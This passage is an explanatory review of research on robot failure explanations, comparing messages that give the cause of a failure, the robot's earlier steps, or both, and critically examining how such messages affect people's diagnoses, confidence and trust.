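# How task context and action history shape explanations of what autonomous systems do

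## What an explanation of a robot's behaviour can contain

Autonomous systems carry out tasks as sequences of steps without a person directing each step. They include household and factory robots, automated cars, and software agents that browse the web or write code. When one fails, the people present may have to fix the problem, although they usually did not build the system and cannot inspect its internal workings. Researchers in human-robot interaction and explainable AI (the study of how to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people) have therefore studied what a system's explanation of its own failure should contain. Such an explanation can name the action that failed, the actions before it, and the circumstance that caused the failure.

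Take a robot that has to carry a milk carton from the dining table to the kitchen counter. It drives to the table, scans the objects there, and stops. Das, Banerjee and Chernova, in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), simulated failures like this one and scripted four kinds of message about them. Lightly reworded, the messages for a carton that stands behind something else are these:

| Type of explanation | What it names | Message | Label in the original studies |
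|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | The failed action | The robot could not find the carton. | AB |
| Context | The failed action and its cause | The robot could not find the carton because another object hides it. | CB |
| History-only | Earlier actions and the failed action | The robot finished scanning the table but could not find the carton. | AB-H or ABH |
| Context-and-history | Earlier actions, the failed action and its cause | The robot finished scanning the table but could not find the carton because another object hides it. | CB-H or CBH |

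*Action history* means the steps a system took before the moment that needs explaining. *Task context* means the circumstances that account for an outcome, such as the object in the way in this example or a low battery in another. A robot can also stop without any message, which Das and colleagues described in 2021 as the standard for deployed robots.

Context and history tell the reader different things about a failure. In the fault classification that Das and colleagues use, a robot can fail to detect an object because something hides it or because it is not there. Someone has to clear the view in the first case and fetch the carton in the second. The action-only message leaves both possibilities open. Adding the history locates the fault a little better, since the scan evidently finished, but only the context distinguishes a hidden carton from a missing one.

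Studies differ in how many past actions they count as history. Das and colleagues include only the last action that succeeded. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, include several. Their inspection robot reports that it left its starting point, followed its path, and slowed to a stop. People in that study had just watched a video of the robot, so part of this history repeated what they had already seen. History can also be hard to separate from context. The same robot explains its failure by saying that it had been working hard earlier and was low on power. The hard work is a past event, just as the departure is, but it counts as context because facts are classified by their role in the explanation, and this one accounts for the failure.

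### Explaining a plan and explaining a failure

Much of the earlier research on explaining sequences of actions dealt with a robot's choice of plan and did not cover breakdowns. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveys this work. It formally defines a planning problem by the actions open to a system, the states it can be in, and the cost of moving from one state to another. A planning algorithm takes the problem and a desired property, such as lowest cost, and returns a plan, which is a list of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. A person then asks "Why this plan?" or "Why not that one?" A satisfactory answer lets the person check that the alternative lacks the desired property, or has it but is still no better.

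On this account, people need such answers because they cannot compute as much as the planner can or because they have a different picture of the problem. For example, someone who believes a door is open will find a long detour absurd until they learn that the door is locked. Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly exclude plans that fail and other matters that arise while a plan is running.

A robot's plan can puzzle people even when nothing has gone wrong. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, describe a robot that has to load used cups into a dishwasher. Although it stands near the table with the cups, it first goes to open the dishwasher, because it cannot open the door with its gripper full. Wang and colleagues asked 33 people to rate the usefulness of explanations for surprising actions like this on a five-point scale. Explanations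 that gave the relevant circumstances averaged 4.38, compared with 1.53 for those that only named the action. Adding a further, redundant action to the circumstances lowered the average to 4.06. Task context therefore seems to matter for explaining plans as well as failures. However, participants rated explanations of written scenarios, and people can find an explanation useful without understanding the robot any better.

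Das and colleagues define a failure explanation for cases in which an action fails unexpectedly and halts a plan that was sound to begin with. Their sample question is why the robot, already at the table, did not pick up the drink. Justifying the plan would not help the person, who needs to know the cause of the failure in a form that lets them help the robot recover.

Explaining real robots requires both sorts of explanation, and some that fall in between. *HEXAR* (2026), which presents a system for generating explanations across a robot's modules, includes a test case in which the robot is working normally but the user questions how it moves. In another, a joystick controller that someone left enabled overrides the robot's navigation. In a third, the planner produces a plan that does not fulfil the request. This third case fits neither definition well, because the robot may execute every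 step of the faulty plan correctly and still fail the user.

### Understanding, confidence, trust and reliance

An explanation can change several things about the person who reads it, and they need not change together.

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of what the system did, why, and what it can do. Understanding is how accurate that idea is, and experimenters usually test it by asking people to diagnose a failure. Das and colleagues asked people to identify the cause of each failure and its solution. Robb and colleagues had people choose what had happened from a list and scored each answer 0 or 1. Both tests deal with single failures, so they are weaker evidence of what people think the robot could do on another day.

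*Confidence* is how sure the person is of the diagnosis. Robb and colleagues asked for it directly, on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on the system. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire; Robb and colleagues used one with seven items. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and on trust in machines, gives a somewhat stricter definition that later work keeps returning to. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the system influence this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to action.

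*Reliance*, that last step, is what the person does with the system. They may accept its output, hand it a task, or put money on it. Violette, Wu and colleagues, in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), let people bet on either a robot's success or a coin toss. Another measure, weight of advice, is how far people move from their first estimate towards a machine's. Someone who guesses 100, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

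Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, though many papers have treated them as measures of the same thing. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments that both claimed to study trust. One measured how often people followed a machine's prediction about whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that certain explanations made them follow it more often. The other surveyed people about an algorithm for university admissions, and found that explaining its inner workings left trust unchanged. The results are compatible, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust. Scharowski and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them about equally. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments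 on user trust, likewise reports several studies in which questionnaire answers did not match behaviour.

Lee and See give reasons why an operator who trusts a machine may still not use it. The operator may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also matter. A rise in trust scores on a questionnaire after an explanation is therefore fairly weak evidence about later behaviour.

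More reliance is not always better. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and separate *over-reliance*, accepting wrong advice, from *under-reliance*, rejecting correct advice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses lawyers' use of AI, uses two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. A person who accepts everything scores perfectly on the first rate and zero on the second. If the machine is right nine times out of ten, that person will look like a very good user most of the time, and a single count of agreement will hide their failure to catch errors.

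### Two kinds of calibration

*Calibration* means a match between a judgement and the facts it is about. In research on failure explanations, the word has two uses, which concern different facts.

One is the match between a person's confidence and the accuracy of their own diagnosis. Psychologists have a simple measure for it, which Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, set out in a study of how people judge probabilities:

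gap = mean confidence − share of answers correct

Suppose a person diagnoses five robot failures, reports an average confidence of 80%, and gets two right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. A negative gap is underconfidence, and a positive gap is overconfidence in one's understanding, which Robb and colleagues call *misplaced confidence*.

Robb and colleagues do not report the gap itself. They report how much confidence and correctness each changed once people had read the explanation. With both on the same scale, subtracting one change from the other gives the change in the gap:

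change in gap = change in confidence − change in accuracy

This shows whether an explanation pushed people towards overconfidence, but not whether they ended up overconfident. Someone who was too unsure of a correct diagnosis can become better calibrated by gaining confidence.

The gap between confidence and accuracy has two further limits. First, it is an average, so it doesn't measure how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A person who reports 50% confidence every time and is right half the time has a gap of zero, but their confidence is no help in deciding which answers to believe. Researchers treat this ability as a separate skill, usually called resolution or sensitivity. Second, the gap depends on the choice of questions. Winman and colleagues note that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers sample questions at random from a natural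 setting instead of picking tricky ones. Experimenters who study robot failures pick or build the failures they show, so the size of a gap in one experiment may not carry over to a real kitchen. Comparisons between groups that faced the same failures are safer.

A cue can also raise people's confidence without making their answers more accurate. Chen, Ren and Guo (2026), in *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment*, had people check translations labelled as the work of an expert, a student or an unspecified translator. The labels were unrelated to quality, but the expert label made people more overconfident when they judged faulty passages and more likely to leave the faults in place. A translator's title is very different from a robot's list of completed steps, so the result supports only the general point about cues.

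The other use of the word concerns the match between a person's trust and the system's real reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. Both have caused problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Trust can also be more or less specific. A person may trust a robot to grasp a carton but doubt that it can find one, or trust it in a tidy kitchen but not in a cluttered one. Lee and See count this kind of discrimination as part of appropriate trust.

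A person can achieve one of these matches without the other. Someone can diagnose the hidden carton correctly, be rightly sure of it, and still expect far too much of the robot tomorrow. The match between confidence and accuracy is also easier to measure, because both run from 0 to 100% and one can be subtracted from the other. Trust on a seven-item questionnaire and a robot's success rate share no such scale. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes software for tracking trust calibration while people use an AI system, reports that every session began with a reading of too little trust, before the person had exchanged a single message with the system. That reading was an artefact of how the software compared an objective score with a subjective one. To show that an explanation improves the calibration of trust, an experiment would have to vary the robot's reliability and check whether trust changes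 with it, because a rise in trust alone may be unwarranted.

### What trust can rest on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in a machine into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does, now and in the past: how reliable it is, how predictable, how good at the task. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent. Trust that draws on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust that rests on one. (Their word "context" refers to the individual, organisational and cultural setting in which trust develops, and has nothing to do with task context.)

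The distinction between performance, process and purpose information applies reasonably well to failure messages, although it was not written for them. Action history gives limited performance information, because it covers some steps of a single run and judging reliability requires the outcomes of many runs. Task context is closest to process information. A person who learns that the robot missed the carton because another object hid it can infer that the robot finds things by looking, and that it will probably fail again when something blocks its view. This kind of knowledge makes trust specific. A low battery fits less well, because it reveals little about the robot's methods beyond its need for charging. Neither action history nor task context gives information about the robot's purpose.

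People also reason from one kind of information to another, inferring how a machine works from what it does or predicting what it will do from how it works. Lee and See think that designs which make these inferences easier should lead to more appropriate trust, but they warn that "the mere availability of information" does not guarantee it. This warning applies with some force to history-only explanations, which report the steps the robot completed and leave the reader to infer why the next one failed. Readers who have seen plenty of robots may infer the cause correctly, but the message contains nothing to correct those who get it wrong.

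## A household robot that fails to fetch an object

The milk-carton messages come from an experiment on whether context and history help people without robotics training diagnose a failure and choose a remedy. Das and colleagues concluded that an explanation should contain both, but their data support including context much better than they support including history.

### From a failed action to its cause

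The robot was a simulated Fetch, a wheeled research robot with one arm, a gripper and a camera that records depth as well as colour. Its job was to carry one of five objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, using seven actions:

1. *Move*: drive to a location.
2. *Segment*: separate the parts of the camera image that belong to objects.
3. *Detect*: put a name to each object.
4. *Find grasp*: compute possible positions for the gripper.
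5. *Grasp*: bring the arm into one of those positions and close the gripper.
6. *Lift*: raise the arm.
7. *Place*: put the object down at its destination.

The software gave each action a status of 0 while it was running, 1 once it was complete, and −1 if it had gone wrong. A failure was any moment when an action had the status −1. The record therefore showed which action had failed, but not why.

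Das and colleagues drew up a fault tree to get from the action to the reason. *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (Dziak, 2023) describes this engineering tool as a chart with an unwanted event at the top and the factors that could have produced it below, joined by logic gates. The robot's tree linked each type of failure to its possible causes, six in all, and each cause to one remedy that a person could carry out but the robot could not. A detection failure could mean the object was absent or hidden. A failure to plan the arm's motion could mean the object was too far away or too close to other things. One of the navigation failures was an error in the robot's controller.

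In the carton example, the robot has reached the table and scanned it, so *move* and *segment* both have the status 1, and *detect* has just changed to −1. These values lead to the detection branch of the tree, where two causes remain. The explanation "The robot could not find the carton" leads a person to the same branch. Adding that the robot finished its scan does not narrow the causes further, because anyone who knows that detection comes after scanning in the plan could have inferred it. Most people do not know the order of the steps, so the extra clause might help them rule out some wrong guesses, such as that the robot never looked at the table.

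Participants could not tell from either message alone which of the two causes was responsible. The experiment showed each cause equally often, so a participant with only the message would have been right about half the time. Participants needed the context to identify the cause and therefore the remedy.

The robot could also skip the diagnosis and ask for what it needs. Das and colleagues cite Knepper and others, who found that a robot's requests for help succeeded when they were targeted and told the listener what to do. Das and colleagues did not use this approach because they did not want to assume that the robot can identify the right remedy. But each cause in their fault tree has exactly one remedy, so a robot that can identify the cause could look up the remedy. They did not test such a request, which might have done better than any of the four messages they tested.

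### Six failures without help, twelve with it

Participants first watched three videos of the robot doing its job successfully. They then saw six failures, one for each cause, without any explanation. For each failure they watched animated snapshots of the actions that led up to it and looked at three views of the final scene, then named the cause and suggested a solution.

Twelve new failures followed, two for each cause. Each of four groups now read one of the four types of explanation with each failure, and a fifth group still got none. After each of these trials, participants saw how accurate their answers had been.

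Das and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the given answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the person gave. Each participant's improvement was their F1 score on the twelve later failures minus their F1 score on the first six, calculated separately for causes and solutions.

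The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They removed ten who got everything right on the six unexplained failures, assuming these people were not novices. That left 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each group.

### Context helped people find the cause

To test the effect of context, Das and colleagues combined the two groups whose explanations included it, one with history and one without. They compared this combined group with a combination of the two groups that had read only about actions, and with the group that had received no explanation.

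Context helped people identify causes (F(2,67) = 6.95, p = 0.0018). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a result at least this large if context made no difference. People who read the context improved more than those who had no explanation (p = 0.0012) and those who read only about actions (p = 0.014). The second comparison matters more because it shows that the benefit did not come merely from having something to read.

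This is partly unsurprising, because "The object is hidden from view" almost answers the question of why the robot failed. Asking people to suggest a solution is a better test, since the message does not name one, but the evidence there was weaker. The overall effect of context on solutions was only a trend. The significant difference was between people who read the context and people who read nothing (p = 0.007), so it is unclear whether context was better than a bare statement of the failed action.

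### Did history help?

The test of history worked the same way. Das and colleagues merged the history-only group with the context-and-history group, and merged the two groups whose explanations lacked history. History had a significant effect on identifying causes (F(2,67) = 3.36, p = 0.04), but no significant overall effect on identifying solutions (F(2,67) = 1.38, p = 0.25). In pairwise comparisons, people whose explanations included history improved more than people who received no explanation, both on causes (p = 0.003) and on solutions (p = 0.006). The researchers think that knowing the last completed action helps people gauge how far the robot got, and therefore where the problem is.

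The idea is reasonable, but these comparisons do not test it. People in the merged history groups had an explanation and the comparison group had none, so the difference may come from having any explanation at all. About half of the people in the history groups had also read the context, which helps on its own. Isolating the effect of history requires comparing history-only with action-only explanations, and context-and-history with context explanations. Das and colleagues report neither comparison, nor do they report a merged comparison of history with no history among people who all had an explanation.

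They do say that they chose to automate context-and-history explanations because these had the highest scores of the four types. But the scores are weak evidence, because each group had only 13 to 15 people and no test shows that these explanations beat the context explanations.

There is also a problem with the figures themselves. When an F value and a pairwise t value come from the same analysis of three groups, the square of t cannot exceed twice F:

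t² ≤ (number of groups − 1) × F

For history and solutions, the reported t for history against no explanation is 3.19. Its square is about 10.1, while twice F is 2.76. For causes, the square of the reported t is about 11.9 and twice F is 6.72. In a single three-group analysis, the square of t cannot exceed twice F. The F and t values for history therefore cannot come from the same analysis, although the reported degrees of freedom suggest that they do. Perhaps the researchers used a different statistical model for each. Without the raw data it is hard to know which figure to believe, so the very low p-values for history deserve less weight.

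The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from including history. With 14 people in each of two groups, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of one clause in a message.

The study also tested only a single step of history, added to a message for people who had just watched snapshots of the robot's actions. Someone who walks into the kitchen after the robot has stopped might gain more from the same sentence, because they saw none of those actions. A longer history might help more, or it might make the useful part harder to find. Das and colleagues assumed that explanations could be as long as necessary and left the drawbacks of length to later research. Robb and colleagues later adapted the same types of explanation to their remote inspection robot, with a longer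 history.

One limit on what the results show about ordinary households, for both context and history, is that the study excluded the ten participants with perfect scores. Excluding them makes sense if the question is how to help people who need help, and it should not favour one type of explanation, because the same rule applied to every group. But some of the ten may have been ordinary people who could see what was wrong, so the average benefit across everyone who might own such a robot is probably smaller than among the participants who remained.

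Participants also saw an accuracy score after each trial, which a robot at home would not give its owner. Every cause came up twice, so participants could learn from the first occurrence how to answer the second. Context explanations made this easy because each cause had its own wording, whereas the action-only message was the same for an absent carton and a hidden one. Some of the advantage of context may therefore have come from learning which phrase went with which answer.

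### Failures that people can see and failures they cannot

Das and colleagues also divided the causes into two groups. *External* failures come from conditions in the environment, and a person can usually see them. An object out of the arm's reach is a plausible example. *Internal* failures, which might include a controller error, often come from hardware or software and leave no visible sign in the scene. Explanations probably matter more for internal failures, where looking at the robot doesn't help.

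This time they compared all five groups separately. The degrees of freedom imply 67 participants instead of 70, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

| Type of failure | Task | Overall effect of explanation type | Pairwise differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Cause | F(4,62) = 3.53, p = 0.01 | Context-and-history better than action-only (p = 0.017) and than no explanation (p = 0.027) |
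| External | Solution | F(4,62) = 2.16, p = 0.083 | History-only better than no explanation, as a trend (p = 0.073) |
| Internal | Cause | F(4,62) = 4.39, p = 0.003 | Context-and-history better than no explanation (p = 0.0018) |
| Internal | Solution | F(4,62) = 2.37, p = 0.061 | Context-and-history better than no explanation (p = 0.044) |

The researchers conclude that context-and-history explanations are valuable for both internal and external failures, and especially for internal ones. The first claim holds if the comparison is with no explanation. The second is not established, because they report only separate tests for each type of failure, not a test of whether the benefit was larger for internal failures. The smaller p-values for internal failures only suggest that it was.

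The comparison with action-only explanations also does not isolate the effect of history. A context-and-history explanation adds both the cause and the previous step, and the earlier result for context is enough to account for the improvement. The only comparison that involves history without context is the trend for solutions to external failures, which was measured against people who had no explanation. The trend may reflect a real effect, but it is one marginal result among many comparisons.

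### A model that wrote the explanations

Hand-written messages only work for failures that someone anticipated. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) aimed to automate explanations of failures for non-experts. In the 2021 paper, Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write context-and-history explanations from the robot's internal data. Their design is now mostly of historical interest, because it predates large language models becoming the usual tool for generating text and later generators work from a robot's logs. It still shows what a robot must record before it can explain its failures.

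The network was an *encoder-decoder*, in which one part condenses the input into a list of numbers and another turns those numbers into a sentence.

1. **Collecting the inputs.** The network received the names of the objects near the robot and the name of the object it was supposed to fetch. It also received measurements: the robot's speed, its distances from the goal and from the target, the target's distances from other objects, whether the target was among the objects present, and the status of each action. Each name entered as a *word embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a word.
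2. **Encoding the scene.** The encoder read the names of nearby objects one at a time. At each name it combined the new word with its summary of the previous ones, which can be written hᵢ = GRU(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). Here xᵢ is the current name, hᵢ is the updated summary, and GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a network component that learns what to keep from earlier items and what to discard.
3. **Joining the information.** The network attached the final summary to the measurements and the name of the target. This combined list was the decoder's starting point.
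4. **Weighting the inputs.** Before each word, an *attention* mechanism assigned weights to the available information, so that some features counted for more than others in the choice of that word.
5. **Writing the sentence.** The decoder used the weighted information, its own previous state and the last word it had produced to calculate a probability for every possible next word. It chose the most probable one and repeated the process until it produced a marker for the end of the sentence.

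The action statuses give the action history by showing which steps are complete, while the distances and the list of objects provide evidence about the cause of the failure. For example, if the carton is hidden, the simulator's data can show that it is on the table even though detection has failed. The method depends on having such a record, which a real robot that can't see the carton may not have.

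The training data came from 60 simulated kitchen runs. Each run had 15 to 20 normal timesteps followed by ten in which the robot kept retrying the failed action. The researchers labelled the failed timesteps with context-and-history explanations and the normal ones with short descriptions such as "robot moving to dining table". They trained ten versions of the network on different selections of the kitchen runs and tested each version on 12 runs in an office, which the training data did not include.

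On average, 81.81% of the explanations in the office matched the intended sentence exactly. This criterion is strict because a correct explanation in slightly different words would count as wrong. The test was lenient in other ways. The office had different objects and locations, but each corresponded to one in the kitchen, and the robot, the task and the six causes were the same. The 120 failed timesteps also came from only 12 failures, ten from each, so they amounted to far fewer than 120 independent tests.

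The network sometimes gave the wrong cause, not just poor wording. It was good at recognising that the arm could not plan its motion, but it struggled to distinguish an object that was too far away from one that was too close to its neighbours. In these cases it found the right branch of the fault tree but sometimes picked the wrong cause within it. A person who trusted such an explanation might push the carton nearer to the robot when they should have moved the things around it. The network also confused some causes across branches, explaining certain controller errors as problems with an object's position.

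### Comparing the generated and scripted versions

A second experiment tested whether people could use the generated explanations. Removing perfect scorers left 41 of the 45 recruits, again in groups of 12 to 15. Everyone first saw unexplained failures in the kitchen, then the 12 failures in the office. For the office failures, one group had no explanations, another read hand-written explanations that included context and history, and a third read explanations generated by the network.

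The generated explanations improved the identification of causes compared with no explanation (p = 0.00049) and did not differ significantly from the hand-written ones (p = 0.97). For solutions, the hand-written explanations were significantly better than none (p = 0.038), but the generated ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). The two kinds of explanation again did not differ significantly (p = 0.974).

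Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations were just as effective. They may well be right, since the averages must have been very close. But a non-significant difference does not show that two things are equal, and with groups this small, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. To show equivalence, they would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then rule out anything larger.

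The choice of network also makes the result look better. Of the ten trained versions, the researchers used the one that did best on the office failures, and participants then saw its explanations of those same failures. The office was not in the training data, but a fairer test would also have picked the version using one set of failures and shown participants explanations of another. The 81.81% is the average of all ten versions, so it does not give the error rate of the explanations participants read.

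The second experiment adds no evidence about history either, because both sets of explanations contained context and history, and there was no context-only group for comparison.

### When the stated context is wrong or irrelevant

In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021), from the same laboratory, return to the problem of obtaining context. They acknowledge that the earlier approach did not extend to new situations because people had to annotate every relevant circumstance in advance. They also consider the earlier messages too vague. "The credit card is occluded" is correct, but saying that the card is underneath a newspaper is more helpful.

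The replacement started from a *scene graph*, which describes an image as a set of objects and the relations between them. For example, it might record that the credit card is "underneath" the newspaper. A network trained on simulated household scenes predicted such relations with 84.9% accuracy, but it was given the correct outlines and names of the objects, which a real robot would first have to obtain. The system then collected every relation involving the object the robot had failed to pick up. The simpler version listed them all in its explanation. The ranked version compared the relations in pairs, estimated which of the two better accounted for the failure, and kept only the highest-ranked ones.

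Das and Chernova tested these explanations with 90 people in six groups of 15. Each person diagnosed 16 failures without help and then 16 different ones under their group's condition. Across all failures, people who read ranked explanations improved significantly more at identifying causes than people who read the full list, the older context explanations, or no explanation (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The full list contained the relevant relation, but it also included other facts about the scene, such as what else the object was near. The context was therefore useful partly because the ranked explanations selected the right circumstance.

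Some failures in this experiment depended on a property of the object, such as a vase being fragile. The older context explanations could only express a limited set of spatial causes, so they could not give the real cause of these failures. Das and Chernova report that these explanations made people's understanding worse. People given no explanation can still look for the cause in the scene, but people wrongly told that something is in the way have a reason to stop looking.

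Failures with several spatial causes at once were also harder for the new system. In these cases, only ranked explanations built from the correct relations produced a significant improvement. Those built from the network's own predictions did not, and the researchers say their network still needed to get better at detecting multiple failures.

None of these explanations includes action history. The new messages follow the pattern "The robot could not pick up the object because…". The baseline, taken from the earlier experiment, is the context explanation, even though Das and colleagues had identified context-and-history as the most effective type. There was still no comparison that isolated the effect of history from that of context.

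## An inspection robot seen only from a distance

The studies of the household robot never compared explanations that differed only in whether they included history. Robb and colleagues came closer to that comparison with a robot that inspects an industrial site. They gave each type of explanation to a separate group and did not merge the groups afterwards. They also asked people to diagnose every failure before and after reading the explanation, to see what the text had changed.

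An operator using a robot to inspect an offshore wind farm or a nuclear plant can't walk over and look when the robot stops. Robb and colleagues cite earlier work in which people generally trusted remote robots less. They wrote the robot's messages with advice from their industrial partner, the energy company TotalEnergies.

### Diagnoses before and after each explanation

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting people to paid research. They watched seven videos of a simulated robot moving around a gas station. Two videos showed successful missions and served as practice. The other five showed failures, in random order. Each trial had four steps:

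1. The participant watched the video.
2. They chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence.
3. They read the robot's message.
4. They chose again and rated their confidence again.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups, each of which read one type of message throughout. Participants completed a questionnaire about attitudes to robots before the task, to check that the groups did not differ from the start, and the trust questionnaire at the end. The researchers analysed 238 sets of responses, or about 48 per group if the groups were of similar size.

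In one of the videos the robot stopped because its battery was low. The original messages about it are in the first person. Reworded, they are:

| Group | Message about the low battery | Words in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The robot was meant to travel from A to B. | 11 |
| Action-only | The robot could not follow its planned route. | 11 |
| Context | The robot could not follow a route because earlier hard work had left it short of power. | 21 |
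| History-only | The robot set off along its route, then slowed to a halt and could not carry on. | 32 |
| Context-and-history | The robot set off along its route, then slowed to a halt because earlier hard work had left it short of power, so it could not carry on. | 45 |

The control message only restates the robot's goal. It is a better baseline than no message, because people in every group read something and answered twice. If answering a second time were enough to change people's answers or confidence, those changes would also appear in the control group.

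### Correctness, confidence and trust

Each participant received two scores, averaged over the five failures. The change in correctness could range from −1 to 1, and the change in confidence from −100 to 100. Robb and colleagues compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all participants from lowest score to highest and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain.

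| Outcome | Overall test | Significant differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Change in correctness | χ²(4) = 70.53, p < 0.001 | Context and context-and-history each improved more than control, action-only and history-only |
| Change in confidence | χ²(4) = 75.38, p < 0.001 | Context, history-only and context-and-history each rose more than control |
| Trust after the task | χ²(4) = 16.91, p = 0.002 | Context-and-history was higher than control and action-only |

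The type of message affected diagnosis and confidence much more than trust. It accounted for about 30% of the variation in ranks for correctness, 32% for confidence and 7% for trust. Each share is the χ² divided by 237, one less than the number of participants.

Correctness rose only when the message gave the context, which again nearly reveals the answer. Correctness hardly changed in the control group. People who read the action-only or history-only message did slightly but not significantly worse than the control group.

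The wording may have contributed to that slight decline, if it was real. A message about being unable to follow a planned route sounds like a navigation fault, so it could steer people away from correctly guessing a battery problem. This is speculation, because the researchers do not report which wrong answers people chose.

Robb and colleagues conclude that history increases trust and confidence and helps people keep an accurate mental model, "but only if context is also included". That condition fits the results on correctness but not those on confidence, which the history-only message also raised. Trust was highest with context-and-history explanations, but the researchers report no significant difference between these and context-only explanations, so it is unclear whether history adds to trust once people know the cause. They report no such difference for correctness either. As in the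 household study, the evidence strongly supports giving the cause but only weakly supports adding earlier steps to it.

### Confidence without better answers

The history-only message produced the study's most interesting result. People who read it gained significantly more confidence than the control group, while their correctness fell relative to the control group, though not significantly. Robb and colleagues take this as evidence that history without context "might lead to" misplaced confidence. Their caution is appropriate, because the study shows that people became surer of diagnoses that had not improved, but not that the message made those diagnoses worse.

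An example with invented numbers shows how the two change scores combine. Suppose one participant reads history-only messages about five failures:

| Failure | Answer before | Confidence before | Answer after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 60 | Right | 75 |
| 2 | Wrong | 40 | Wrong | 60 |
| 3 | Right | 70 | Right | 80 |
| 4 | Wrong | 30 | Wrong | 55 |
| 5 | Right | 50 | Wrong | 65 |
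| Average | 0.60 | 50 | 0.40 | 67 |

The calculations are:

- change in correctness = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20
- change in confidence = 67 − 50 = 17 points, or 0.17
- gap before = 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10
- gap after = 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27
- change in gap = 0.17 − (−0.20) = 0.37

This invented participant starts out slightly underconfident and ends up clearly overconfident.

Suppose instead that the fifth answer had stayed right. Correctness would be 0.60 both times, and the gap would move from −0.10 to 0.07. Confidence would still have risen by 17 points with no gain in accuracy, but the participant would be slightly better calibrated. This version may be closer to what happened, since the observed fall in correctness was not significant. Robb and colleagues do not test the change in the gap or report the starting levels that would show whether the extra confidence was misplaced.

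Averages also hide whether confidence rose on right answers or wrong ones. In the example, it rose on both. The published results do not separate the two, so most of the extra confidence may have gone to answers that were already right, or to wrong ones. The second possibility would be much more worrying, because an operator who is sure of the wrong cause may stop looking for the right one or send out a repair crew with the wrong parts.

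### Higher trust in a robot that kept failing

All five groups watched the same robot complete two missions and fail five, so any difference in trust came from the messages. People who read context-and-history explanations might have had good reason to trust the robot more. A low battery is easy to fix, and knowing about it could help someone predict when the robot will stop again. But they might also have trusted the robot more because it sounded articulate. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because the robot's reliability never varied.

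Robb and colleagues write that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error, but their design can't support this claim. They measured trust only once, after all seven videos, so they can't show that it fell after the failures or that it later recovered. They found that one group ended the session with more trust than two others.

### What else differed between the messages

The messages differed in length as well as content. For the low battery, confidence rose with the three longer messages (21, 32 and 45 words) but not with the two 11-word messages. Trust was highest with the longest message. The history-only message is almost three times as long as the action-only message, so its effect on confidence could come from the steps it describes or simply from the amount of text. Correctness did not follow length, since the 21-word context message helped people find the cause and the 32-word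 history-only message did not.

The context message and the context-and-history message both include the robot's earlier hard work, a past event that counts as context, so comparing them does not compare no history with some history. The longer message adds only the departure and the gradual stop, which participants had just seen on video. History could therefore look useless even if the right piece of history were very useful. Robb and colleagues give the wording only for the low battery, so it is unclear whether the messages for the other four failures had the same overlap.

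The participants were lay people, and the researchers expect that expert operators might prefer shorter explanations. Experts may also be less easily misled, since someone who has run inspection robots for years would probably think of several possible causes for "slowed to a stop", while a newcomer might settle on one.

All of this comes from a three-page extended abstract, and there seems to be no fuller version. Robb's web page, *Selected Publications*, lists papers from as late as 2025 but only the short version of this study, though it may leave out a longer one. There also seems to be no direct replication with robots, although studies of people checking the work of AI agents have found a similar pattern. The finding of misplaced confidence is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is not yet an established effect.

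### Reasons that contain no information

Research outside robotics suggests possible reasons why a message that gives no cause might make people more confident. Some of it studies *placebic* explanations, which have the form of an explanation but add no information.

The term goes back to an experiment at a library copying machine. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason (the person asking was in a rush) or a placebic one (the person asking had to make copies). The favour was small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if the person asking had more.

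| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
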